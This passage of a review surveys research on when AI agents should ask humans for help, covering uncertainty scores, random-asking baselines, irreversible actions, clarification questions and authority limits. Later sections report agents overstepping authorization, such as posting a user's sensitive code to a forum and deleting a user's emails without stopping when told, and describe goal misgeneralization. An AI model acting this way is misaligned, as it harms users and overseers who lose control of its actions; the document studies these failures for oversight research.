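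In all four combinations of model and task, the forecast became more overconfident as the attempt went on. Qwen's forecast on ALFWorld was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. These errors partly cancel when averaged over the whole attempt. An agent that used this forecast with a fixed threshold would ask for help too often at the start and too rarely near the end, when an attempt is most likely to be in trouble.

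ALFWorld includes a hand-written planner that can plan the rest of a task from the agent's current position. Lin and colleagues used the length of that plan as the distance to the goal and counted the first step that increased it as the agent's first error. This error came, on average, about a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Just before it, the average stated confidence in the action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. The agent later recovered the lost progress in about six out of ten of these attempts, but usually used too many steps doing so. Only 10% of Qwen's attempts and 8% of Llama's succeeded after a first error.

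## Testing uncertainty signals against asking at random

An expert who knows the task usually improves an agent's results, whenever the agent asks for help. If researchers compare this agent only with one that never asks, they measure the value of the expert and learn little about the uncertainty signal. Random asking is the better control because it gives the agent the same expert and the same number of requests. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this baseline as a mid-point between no supervision and full supervision that may waste requests on uninformative states. Two studies, both by the same four researchers, found random asking much harder to beat than that description suggests.

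### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a computer-generated level. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. In the standard version the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run to the right-hand wall earns as much as one that has learned to fetch the coin. When designers move the coin to a random place, the trained agent jumps over it and continues to the wall.

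This kind of failure, in which an agent acts competently in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Langosco and colleagues. The failure is hard to detect with a doubt score because the agent can be quite sure how to get to the wall, and its action probabilities don't indicate that the wall is the wrong place to go.

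Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent performs better when it can ask for help. They trained it on the standard levels with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy network directly. The expert it asked was a second agent, not a human, also trained with PPO but on levels where the coin had moved. The expert chose one action per request, and the agent then resumed control. The researchers ran every asking method on 1,000 levels with moved coins and plotted the average reward against the ask rate.

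They tried five scores based on the agent's action outputs: the highest probability, the highest logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action the agent picked. The last two can differ from the highest values because the agent draws its action at random from its probabilities. If it gives 0.9 to running and 0.1 to jumping, it will sometimes jump, and the probability of the picked action is then 0.1 rather than 0.9.

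The researchers set the thresholds using the standard levels. For a target ask rate of 20%, for example, they took the value that the agent's highest probability had fallen below on 20% of the training steps. On the changed levels, this threshold produced an ask rate very close to 20%, and the thresholds at other percentiles matched their targets just as well. The agent would have asked more often if the moved coin had made it less sure of its actions overall, but its highest probabilities were spread in much the same way whether its learned goal was right or wrong.

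All five scores still beat the agent on its own, even with very few requests, with no significant difference among them. Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector that measures distance from the training data. The version that took the activity of the agent's penultimate layer as input clearly beat the action-based scores, while the version that took the game image barely did.

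Random asking significantly outperformed all five action-based scores and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

### Where the requests went

In the individual runs the researchers examined, the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, where the level had always ended with a reward in training. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, the only thing that had changed.

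In an invented level of 200 steps, the agent passes the coin during steps 51 to 60, reaches the wall at step 100 and stays there until time runs out. An ask rate of 10% gives it 20 requests. If its doubt score triggers all of them at the wall, none falls in the ten steps near the coin. Random asking puts one request there on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Requests at the wall may still help, since the expert can turn the character round, but the expert controls only one step per request, and the agent is then likely to run right again.

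Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because it brought in the expert at the beginning and in the middle of the level, before the agent had gone wrong. The Deep SVDD version that used the agent's internal activity also asked throughout the level, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin. It seems to have succeeded for the same reason as random asking, not by detecting the anomaly. The version that used the image had the coin in its input, but a coin covers very few pixels.

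### Two helpers trained on the changed levels

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two helper policies directly on the levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert would act. One helper took the game image as input, and the other took only the activity of the agent's penultimate layer. Neither would be available in practice, because designers can seldom train on the situations an agent will meet in deployment.

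Both helpers did far better than every doubt score and random asking. They even beat the expert playing alone, so handing over every decision was not the best use of this expert. Their ask rates depended on the coin in opposite ways:

| Helper's input | Ask rate with coin present | Ask rate with coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper had learned to call the expert when the coin appeared. The second tended to call near ledges, where the character has to jump the right distance or keep walking. In many levels the coin lay on a ledge, so an expert who took over there often collected it, even though the second helper's requests did not depend on the coin's position.

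From this, Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin. Running right always brought the reward during training, so the agent did not need to represent it. If they are correct, no score computed from the agent's action probabilities or late-layer activity could have responded to the coin.

The evidence is indirect, though. Asking at ledges worked so well that the second helper may have had little to gain from a faint trace of the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the internal activity would be a more direct test. The study also used only one late layer, and earlier layers may retain more of the image. It did not include an ensemble either, although training would have rewarded every network in the ensemble for running right.

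*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* changes the training instead. It uses a program that keeps generating levels on which the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and its own. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level has high regret there, so more such levels enter its training. The method reduced goal misgeneralization. Choosing levels only for low return is less reliable, because on some levels even the best policy earns little. With either criterion, the program must be able to generate levels that expose the mistake, whereas requests for help are also meant to cover changes that nobody foresaw.

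Developers would also benefit from knowing in advance which goal a training process will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem. It covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training.

### The same comparison in 19 environments

CoinRun with a moved coin is an extreme case, because the one object that matters had no influence on the agent's training. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *YRC-Bench*, the journal version of *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, made a much broader comparison. YRC stands for "yield and request control". The benchmark has three groups of environments, and in each the agent does much worse than the expert on the test tasks:

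| Group | Environments | What changes at test time | Agent's return as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 grid worlds | Larger or more complex grids | 12–43% |
| Procgen | 11 video games, including CoinRun | Harder levels | 17–55% |
| CLIPort | 5 tabletop tasks for a robot arm | New shapes and colours | 24–74% |

The score includes the penalty for expert steps described earlier. Suppose the expert working alone earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With a cost weight of α = 0.5, each expert step deducts 0.05 points. An agent that also earns 10 points but has the expert act on 40 steps scores 10 − 2 = 8.

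The CoinRun study could plot every threshold, but an agent in use needs a single one. In YRC-Bench, the designers must choose it without access to the test tasks or the expert, so Danesh and colleagues simulate both. They train a weaker copy of the agent, with half the usual training in the games and grid worlds, or with 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. The weaker copy stands in for the agent, the fully trained agent for the expert, and the training tasks for the test tasks.

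The researchers run the weakened copy for 64 episodes, record its doubt scores and take every tenth percentile as a candidate threshold. They keep the candidate with the best cost-adjusted return in the simulation. The procedure assumes that the copy is about as bad at the training tasks as the real agent will be at the test tasks, so the researchers need a rough idea of how the agent will do after deployment. In the experiments, the match was close enough if the copy's return was no more than five times the real agent's.

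The comparison included five scores based on the agent's action outputs and seven versions of Deep SVDD with different inputs. Four simple rules used no doubt score: always use the expert, never use the expert, toss a fair coin at each step, or ask with a fixed probability chosen by the simulation. The last seven methods were helper policies trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, like the helpers in CoinRun. Testing all 23 methods in 19 environments at six cost levels meant evaluating over 2,600 combinations.

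No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random with a fixed probability beat more sophisticated methods, including Deep SVDD, in several environments, and Danesh and colleagues advise practitioners not to overlook it. Methods that relied on the simulation collectively beat those that did not in 14 environments. Random asking also relied on the simulation, so part of its strength comes from a well-chosen ask rate.

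The two families of doubt score tied in sixteen of the nineteen environments. The action-based scores beat Deep SVDD in one of the others and lost to it in two. The action-based scores need no extra network, which is a reason to prefer them when results are tied, but the ties don't show that they pick better moments to ask.

Most methods scored far below the trained helpers. In packing pairs of objects into boxes, the easiest of the robot-arm tasks by this measure, the weakest helper scored 0.83 and the best other method scored 0.73. In the other four tasks, the helpers led by between 21% and 40%.

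Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. When they chose thresholds using the true test results instead of the simulation, performance hardly changed in most environments. When they replaced the threshold rules with policies trained on the test tasks, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the form of the rule, since a single threshold on one score cannot make the agent ask near a ledge only when the coin is on it.

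In 15 environments, helpers that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal activity or action probabilities. The difference was large in the video games and robot tasks, which have rich images, and negligible in the grid worlds. An agent trained only to do a task by itself does not seem to learn much usable information about when it needs help, which agrees with the finding from CoinRun.

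### Simulated experts and fixed prices

Both studies used programs as experts. In the games and grid worlds of YRC-Bench, the expert was an agent trained on the test tasks until it stopped improving, and in the robot tasks it was a scripted solution. Such experts respond instantly, with no time needed to understand the scene. They are also usually better than the agent, which especially helps random asking, because a less reliable expert would sometimes replace a good action with a worse one.

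Results can depend heavily on how researchers simulate people. *Q-OIL* (2026) examines the reverse arrangement, in which a supervisor decides when to step in and the agent learns from the corrections. The simulated supervisor solved only 50–70% of the tasks, like the human participants. The learning methods ranked differently depending on when the supervisor stepped in. HIL did better when the supervisor intervened at random, while HG-DAgger did better when the supervisor reacted to poor actions. Only a supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled reproduced the ranking found with real people. The rankings in YRC-Bench have not been checked against human experts in this way.

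The quality of the expert also matters. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods that let a learning agent consult an automatic controller, then degraded the controller by tuning it badly, biasing its actions or adding noise to its observations. Again, no method was best throughout, but the failures were predictable enough for the paper to propose a rule for choosing a method based on the quality of the expert, the way the task ends and the type of disturbance. Designers can observe all three before training.

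The fixed price per expert step is a more serious limitation, because it suits random asking. A person who takes control for a single step, hands it back and is called again a few seconds later has to reorient each time. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, part of the documentation of a software package for the same problem, includes this cost:

reward = task reward − α·B (if the expert acts) − β·B (if control has just changed hands)

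B is a basic penalty that the user chooses, and α and β weight the two costs. If the agent asks at random with probability p, control switches between agent and human on a share 2p(1 − p) of the steps. At p = 0.1 that is 18%, or about 36 switches in 200 steps, for 20 steps of help. Handing over one continuous stretch of 20 steps would take only two switches. With both weights set to 1, the total cost would be 56B for random asking and 22B for the single handover. Random asking could therefore match a doubt score in these benchmarks and still be a poor way to use a human operator. A doubt score that keeps crossing its threshold would have the same problem.

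### When a doubt score can do better

Let Δ(t) be the increase in expected return if the expert acts instead of the agent at step t. If these gains add up across steps, an uncertainty signal beats random asking at the same ask rate only if the average Δ on the steps where it triggers a request is higher than the average over all steps, regardless of how uncertain the agent is.

In the invented level of 200 steps, suppose that Δ is 0.8 on each of the ten steps near the coin and zero elsewhere. Twenty requests at random steps gain 0.8 on average, twenty at the wall gain nothing, and twenty that include all ten steps near the coin gain 8. In a real task the gains do not simply add up, because each action changes what follows. But the example shows how a score can rise when the agent is in real trouble and still do worse than asking at random.

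Timing matters because Δ often shrinks once the agent has made its mistake. In LavaGap, a grid world in YRC-Bench, stepping into lava is fatal, so a request one step later is worthless. Doubt scores did nearly as well as the trained helpers there. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to the agent being confident on safe squares and much less confident at the edge of the lava. Scores also did about as well as the helpers in DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, and in the game Climber, where they distinguished difficult but familiar obstacles from new kinds of gap. Unlike the coin's position in CoinRun, lava, keys and gaps all affected the agent's reward in training, so training encouraged its network to represent them.

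Jiang and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of help directly, using a four-legged robot that learned when to alert its operator. They compared moments when someone intervened with closely matched moments when the robot continued alone. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). In offline simulation, the learned policy also explored more ground and made more progress after each alert than a threshold rule, a score-based rule and LinUCB, a standard algorithm for learning which choice works best in each situation. They did not include random asking as a baseline, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain would have come from alerts at random moments.

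## Recognising decisions that need human judgement

An agent may need to ask a human about a decision even when it is nearly sure, if a mistake would be serious enough. Suppose the delivery robot is 99% sure that a box in the corridor is rubbish and can drop it into the building's compactor. If the box holds laboratory samples, the loss is 5,000 points, so acting alone has an expected loss of 50. At a fork in the corridor, the robot is only 60% sure which way is shorter, but a wrong turn loses only 30 points, so the expected loss is 12. If the robot asked for help only when its confidence was below a threshold between 60% and 99%, it would ask the operator about the fork but crush the box without asking, even though the box has the higher expected loss.

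Designers need other ways to detect decisions like the one about the box. The right method depends on why a person should decide. The action may be impossible to undo, the instruction may have several reasonable readings, or the decision may belong to someone else.

### Learning which states are irreversible

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) developed PAINT, an early method for agents that practise a task with little supervision, in *When to Ask for Help*. They call a state reversible if the agent can still get back from it to the states where the task starts. A robot arm that pushes its mug off the table has entered an irreversible state because it cannot put the mug back by itself, even though a person could do so in seconds.

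A person has to tell the agent which states are irreversible, but labelling every state would take far too long. Xie and colleagues reduce the number of judgements with a binary search. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck until someone resets it, so each stretch of experience between resets has at most one point where the states change from reversible to irreversible. To find that point in a stretch of 1,000 steps, the person judges step 500, then step 750 if the state at 500 was reversible or step 250 if it was not, and so on. About ten judgements label all 1,000 states.

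PAINT uses these labels to change what the agent learns. From the moment it enters an irreversible state, the agent gets a constant reward of R_min − ε per step, slightly below the worst reward in the task. The value of any action that leads there is then

Q = (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

With R_min = 0, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is −100, and the agent learns to avoid such actions. The labels also train a classifier to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset, and the person who resets it also labels the latest experience.

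PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states in a simulated maze with trenches. In a simulated running task, it needed 8,748 labels, while a comparison method used 3 million. In two robot-arm tasks, the agent requested a reset about once every 25,000 steps.

By the end of training, the maze classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it keeps the agent from wasting time in those places. A deployed robot with the same classifier would call the operator whenever it left its usual route.

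PAINT also requests help only after the agent is stuck. That is soon enough if a human can undo the mistake, as with a mug on the floor, but too late for a box in the compactor. A designer could instead apply the classifier to the predicted next state and have the agent ask before it acts, but the classifier would still need examples of the mistake. In the maze, the agent moved at random after getting stuck because this gave it more irreversible states to learn from. This is a sensible way to learn about trenches in a simulation, but not about mistakes that would do serious harm if made even once.

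### What an agent can guarantee if one mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this harder case mathematically. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. At each of T time steps, the agent receives an input x and either takes an action or asks the expert, who shows what they would do. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at that step. The probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step is the product of these values, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

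The *regret* is the expert's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

R = Π μ(xₜ, expert's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action)

A regret of 0 means the agent is as safe as the expert. A regret close to 1 means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the expert would almost certainly have avoided.

The agent never observes μ, because getting through a step does not reveal how risky it was. It can learn only from the expert's answers, and it needs some reason to believe that an answer for one input applies to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption *local generalization*. If π(x) is the expert's action for input x, there is a constant L such that

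|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

In words, if two situations are similar, the expert's action for one is almost as safe in the other.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent's ask rate falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance. In general, then, an agent that does not keep asking at a steady rate will, in some environments, almost surely cause a catastrophe that the expert would have avoided.

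The proof constructs such an environment. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range split into f equal sections, and there are two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the correct action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so an answer in one section gives no information about its neighbours.

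With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 requests and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a request, and about 900,000 steps fall in them. The agent can only guess in those steps, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. It survives with a probability of e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000, while the expert is perfectly safe. For the example to work, the number of sections has to lie between the number of requests and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

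The agent fails in this environment because the expert's choices follow no pattern that extends beyond a section. The positive theorem excludes this case by assuming that the expert's policy belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. The class of rules "take the ramp if the load weighs more than w kilograms" has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of w sends the lighter of two loads to the ramp and the heavier one to the lift. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

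If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in small regions, both the regret and the ask rate can fall to zero as T grows. If the class meets the stricter requirement of a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the same holds for inputs in any order, even one an adversary chooses.

The algorithm that achieves this keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the expert at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. At other times it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the proposed action only if the expert has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise it asks. The weights limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, while the similarity check uses local generalization to limit how dangerous each one can be. The guarantee therefore depends on both random asking and a distance score much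 like the one Chernova and Veloso used.

The ask rate may fall very slowly. If each input has n numbers, the bound on the ask rate after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, this factor is 0.1. For n = 10 it is 0.72, and it reaches 0.1 only after 10⁴² steps. An agent may do better than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that a robot with a camera would soon need less help.

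The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so the agent will be careless if the expert is. Because the regret compares agent and expert on the inputs the agent met, it does not penalise the agent for getting into a dangerous situation that the expert would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues left open the extension to full reinforcement learning, with irreversible actions and a single attempt.

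### When a question is better than a handover

Deferral does not help with every hard decision. If the robot cannot tell which of two laboratories the sender meant, the remote operator cannot tell either, but the sender can answer in a few seconds and the robot can do the rest. Clarification is better when a person has a fact the agent lacks and the agent has the skill to use it, while deferral is better when the agent lacks the skill or when explaining would take the person longer than doing the task.

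To choose between them, a system needs to separate doubt about the request from doubt about its own ability. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, do this for agents that call software tools. They track uncertainty about what the user wants for each tool parameter, such as the date in a flight search, separately from uncertainty in the model's predictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler method. It prompts the model to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 at each step, separately from its confidence in the action. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state. If the rating reaches a threshold, the agent has to ask the user.

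A rating of this kind does not show whether the answer would be worth the user's time. The standard rule from decision theory is to ask only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possible intention θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if θ is what the user wants. Acting now is worth

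V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ)·U(θ, a)

If a question q has possible answers y, each of which would change the agent's beliefs to b_y, its value is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y)·V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks if VoI(q) is greater than the cost c.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the chemistry laboratory being the right destination and 0.4 to the physics laboratory. A correct delivery earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and asking a question loses 5 points. Acting now earns 60 points on average. Asking ensures a correct delivery and raises this to 100, so the question is worth 40 points and the robot should ask. If the laboratories are next door to each other and a wrong delivery still earns 98 points, acting now earns 99.2 on average. The question is then worth only 0.8 points, less than the 5 lost by asking, so the robot should not ask, even though it is as unsure as before.

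The gain from asking a question should be measured by how much the answer improves results. Many methods instead choose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in entropy, which can lead to pointless questions. Asking which laboratory the sender meant removes 0.67 units of entropy. If the parcel is equally likely to contain books or paper, asking about its contents removes 0.69, so information gain favours that question even though the answer doesn't affect where the robot should go.

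Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's answers. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. One alternative kept asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues' method has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the value of each outcome. In the experiments, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal.

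### Acting first and accepting a correction

A user who is watching can correct a mistake without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in the comparison. Suppose the robot heads for the chemistry laboratory without asking. There is a 0.4 probability that the sender has to redirect it, which carries a penalty of 5 points for the sender's effort plus a penalty for the detour. If the detour penalty is 2 points, acting first has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points, less than the 5 points for a question. If the detour penalty is 10 points, the expected penalty is 6 points, and asking is better. Acting first is not an option when nobody can undo the action.

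In a simulated household where the agent had to plan tasks to suit a user's preferences, this method satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method even did better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and generally asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer. As in the work by Dong and colleagues, a language model simulated the user, so the effort and patience needed to answer questions were assumptions.

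### Choosing between an action, a question and a demonstration

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a robot arm system, UPS, that can respond to uncertainty in different ways. A trained policy proposes ten sequences of movements. A second network predicts what the camera would show after each one, and a vision-language model describes the results in words, for example that the robot puts the block into the right-hand hole. Another vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction and gives a probability to each description and to the option "none of the above". The system keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off, which it sets by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses labelled examples.

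If a single movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the system asks the user which one they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to demonstrate by steering the arm, then trains a small network to correct the original policy.

Models tend to be overconfident in this comparison. Suppose the instruction is to use the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. A model that chooses directly will pick that hole with high confidence. UPS first has the model list possible intentions with their probabilities, including the possibility that the user is left-handed. None of the proposals fits that case, so some of the probability moves to "none of the above".

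Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each attempt during which a person had to intervene. They compared UPS with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and decides when to step in, and with EnsembleDAgger, which calls for help when several networks disagree.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup into one of two bins | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Insert a block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
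| Place a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger queried the user most often, partly because its networks can disagree about a movement even when every option would work, such as different ways to grasp a cup. The comparison between UPS and HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, however long the user took to read and answer it, which favours UPS, but the figures for HG-DAgger leave out the time the person spent watching.

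In the cup task, choosing among the proposals without calibration or questions raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but by only 15 on ambiguous ones. Calibration and questions added another 15 points on the ambiguous ones. However, the number of remaining options does not reliably show why the model is uncertain. Several may also remain because the model has misjudged the predicted images, and the user then has to answer a question about a clear instruction.

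### Coding agents that ask or assume

A vague programming request gives an agent many chances to guess. *ClarEval* (2026) describes how three models responded to a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about side issues and needed three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

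One remedy is to separate detecting missing information from writing code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with underspecified instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, a single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks, while a system that separated the two jobs solved 69.4%. The separated system also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

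The decision to ask still depended on the model's own judgement. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. *CONTRA* instead collects a broad set of possible questions and keeps only those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. This is close to the value-of-information rule, because an answer that leaves the program unchanged has no value. With every method limited to five questions, *CONTRA* had the best combined score for finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones on all four models tested.

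Agents also don't reliably become more careful when a mistake could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of server administration tasks based on real incidents, varying the clarity of the instruction and the damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect. This is a reason to put checks for dangerous actions outside the model.

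### Decisions that belong to someone else

An agent's uncertainty score does not show who is entitled to make a decision. In a hospital, an agent might predict the right dose of a drug with near certainty, but the prescription could still require a doctor's signature. More training would make the agent more certain of the dose without changing that requirement.

Choices between values are also hard to detect, because training takes the reward weights chosen by the designers as given. The delivery robot loses 1 point for each second and 50 for a collision, so it will accept up to a 2% risk of collision to save one second. It can be quite sure that the faster route has the higher return, but that doesn't settle whether people in the corridor should bear the risk. Designers can expose some of these choices by computing the best action under several sets of weights. If the robot would take the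 fast route at −50 for a collision and the slow one at −500, the decision depends on a value judgement, and a person can make it. This method only works for values included in the reward.

The person who delegates a task sets the limits of the agent's authority. In the law of agency, which governs acting for someone else, the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, use this idea to test language model agents. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

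Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software environments, produced 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. The tasks come from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often this happens in everyday use. The true rate on these tasks could be higher, because the researchers counted only the violations they had defined in advance.

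Even among runs in which the agent finished the job, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The rate was also similar whether the unauthorised action did direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), so a check for harm alone would miss many violations.

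Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. It is still a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to notice. Even the lower rate is high, given that the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, but asking about one action does not stop an agent from taking another that it never mentions.

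### Writing the limits as rules

Designers can write limits of this kind as rules that software checks before an action takes effect, which is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the model. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the instruction appears to have been lost when the system condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and did not stop when told to. If the mail program had required Yue's approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted the emails on its own, even after the instruction was lost.

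A combined rule for the delivery robot could require a request if any of these conditions holds:

- the estimated chance of success is below 0.8
- the action is irreversible
- the total spent on the task would exceed €50
- the action is on a list reserved for a named person

| Proposed action | Chance of success | Reversible | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ramp | 0.97 | Yes | €0 | Act alone |
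| Drive through plastic sheeting | 0.55 | Yes | €0 | Ask: low chance of success |
| Put the box into the compactor | 0.99 | No | €0 | Ask: irreversible |
| Book an outside courier | 0.95 | Yes | €80 | Ask: over budget |
| Unlock the medicine store | 0.99 | Yes | €0 | Ask: reserved for the pharmacist |

The conditions are joined by "or" because in a weighted sum, a 99% chance of success could outweigh the fact that compacting can't be undone. The check on success also catches cases that HULA's variance score misses, because the variance is low when the agent is almost sure to fail. The budget applies to the running total because an agent could otherwise make ten purchases of €40 without ever asking a human.

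Only the estimated chance of success has to come from the agent's own predictions. The other conditions depend on what the designers know about the building, and they can also be wrong. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup, so a fixed list of dangerous commands will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lax. A list of forbidden actions also omits any that nobody thought of, such as posting on a forum from the user's account. Designers can instead let the agent act alone only on a list of permitted actions. This covers unforeseen actions, but it produces many more requests for approval, and people who receive too many may stop reading them carefully.

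## Setting the level of doubt at which to ask

Under the combined rule, the delivery robot asks the operator when its estimated chance of success is below 0.8. Whether 0.8 is a sensible limit depends on the designers' goal, which may be to fix the number of requests the operator receives, keep the combined burden of mistakes and requests low, or guarantee a success rate. In a task with many steps, gathering more evidence before asking can also be worthwhile.

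### A threshold for a target ask rate

The simplest way to set a threshold is to take a percentile of the scores from training, as Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun. Suppose the robot's highest action probability was below 0.62 on 2,000 of 10,000 training steps, which makes 0.62 the 20th percentile. If the robot asks whenever that probability is below 0.62, it will ask on about 20% of new steps, as long as they come from the same mix of situations as the training steps.

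Suppose 80% of the training steps were in corridors and 20% were in cluttered halls, and the probability fell below 0.62 in 10% of the corridor steps and 60% of the hall steps. A threshold of 0.62 then gives an ask rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. In a new building where half of the steps are in halls, the same threshold gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%, so an operator who expected 200 requests in 1,000 steps gets 350.

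The ask rate can stay at its target even when conditions change, as it did in CoinRun after the coins had moved. Designers can also keep recomputing the percentile from the agent's recent scores. This holds the ask rate near 20% in any building, but the robot then asks as often on an easy day as on a hard one.

Poor calibration does little harm here, because a percentile depends only on the order of the scores. If the robot reports 0.99 where it should report 0.9, and 0.9 where it should report 0.6, the cutoff rises with the scores and the robot still asks on the same steps. However, the percentile doesn't show how many mistakes fall below the cutoff, so asking on 20% of steps may catch nearly all of them or hardly any.

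### A threshold from the cost of a mistake

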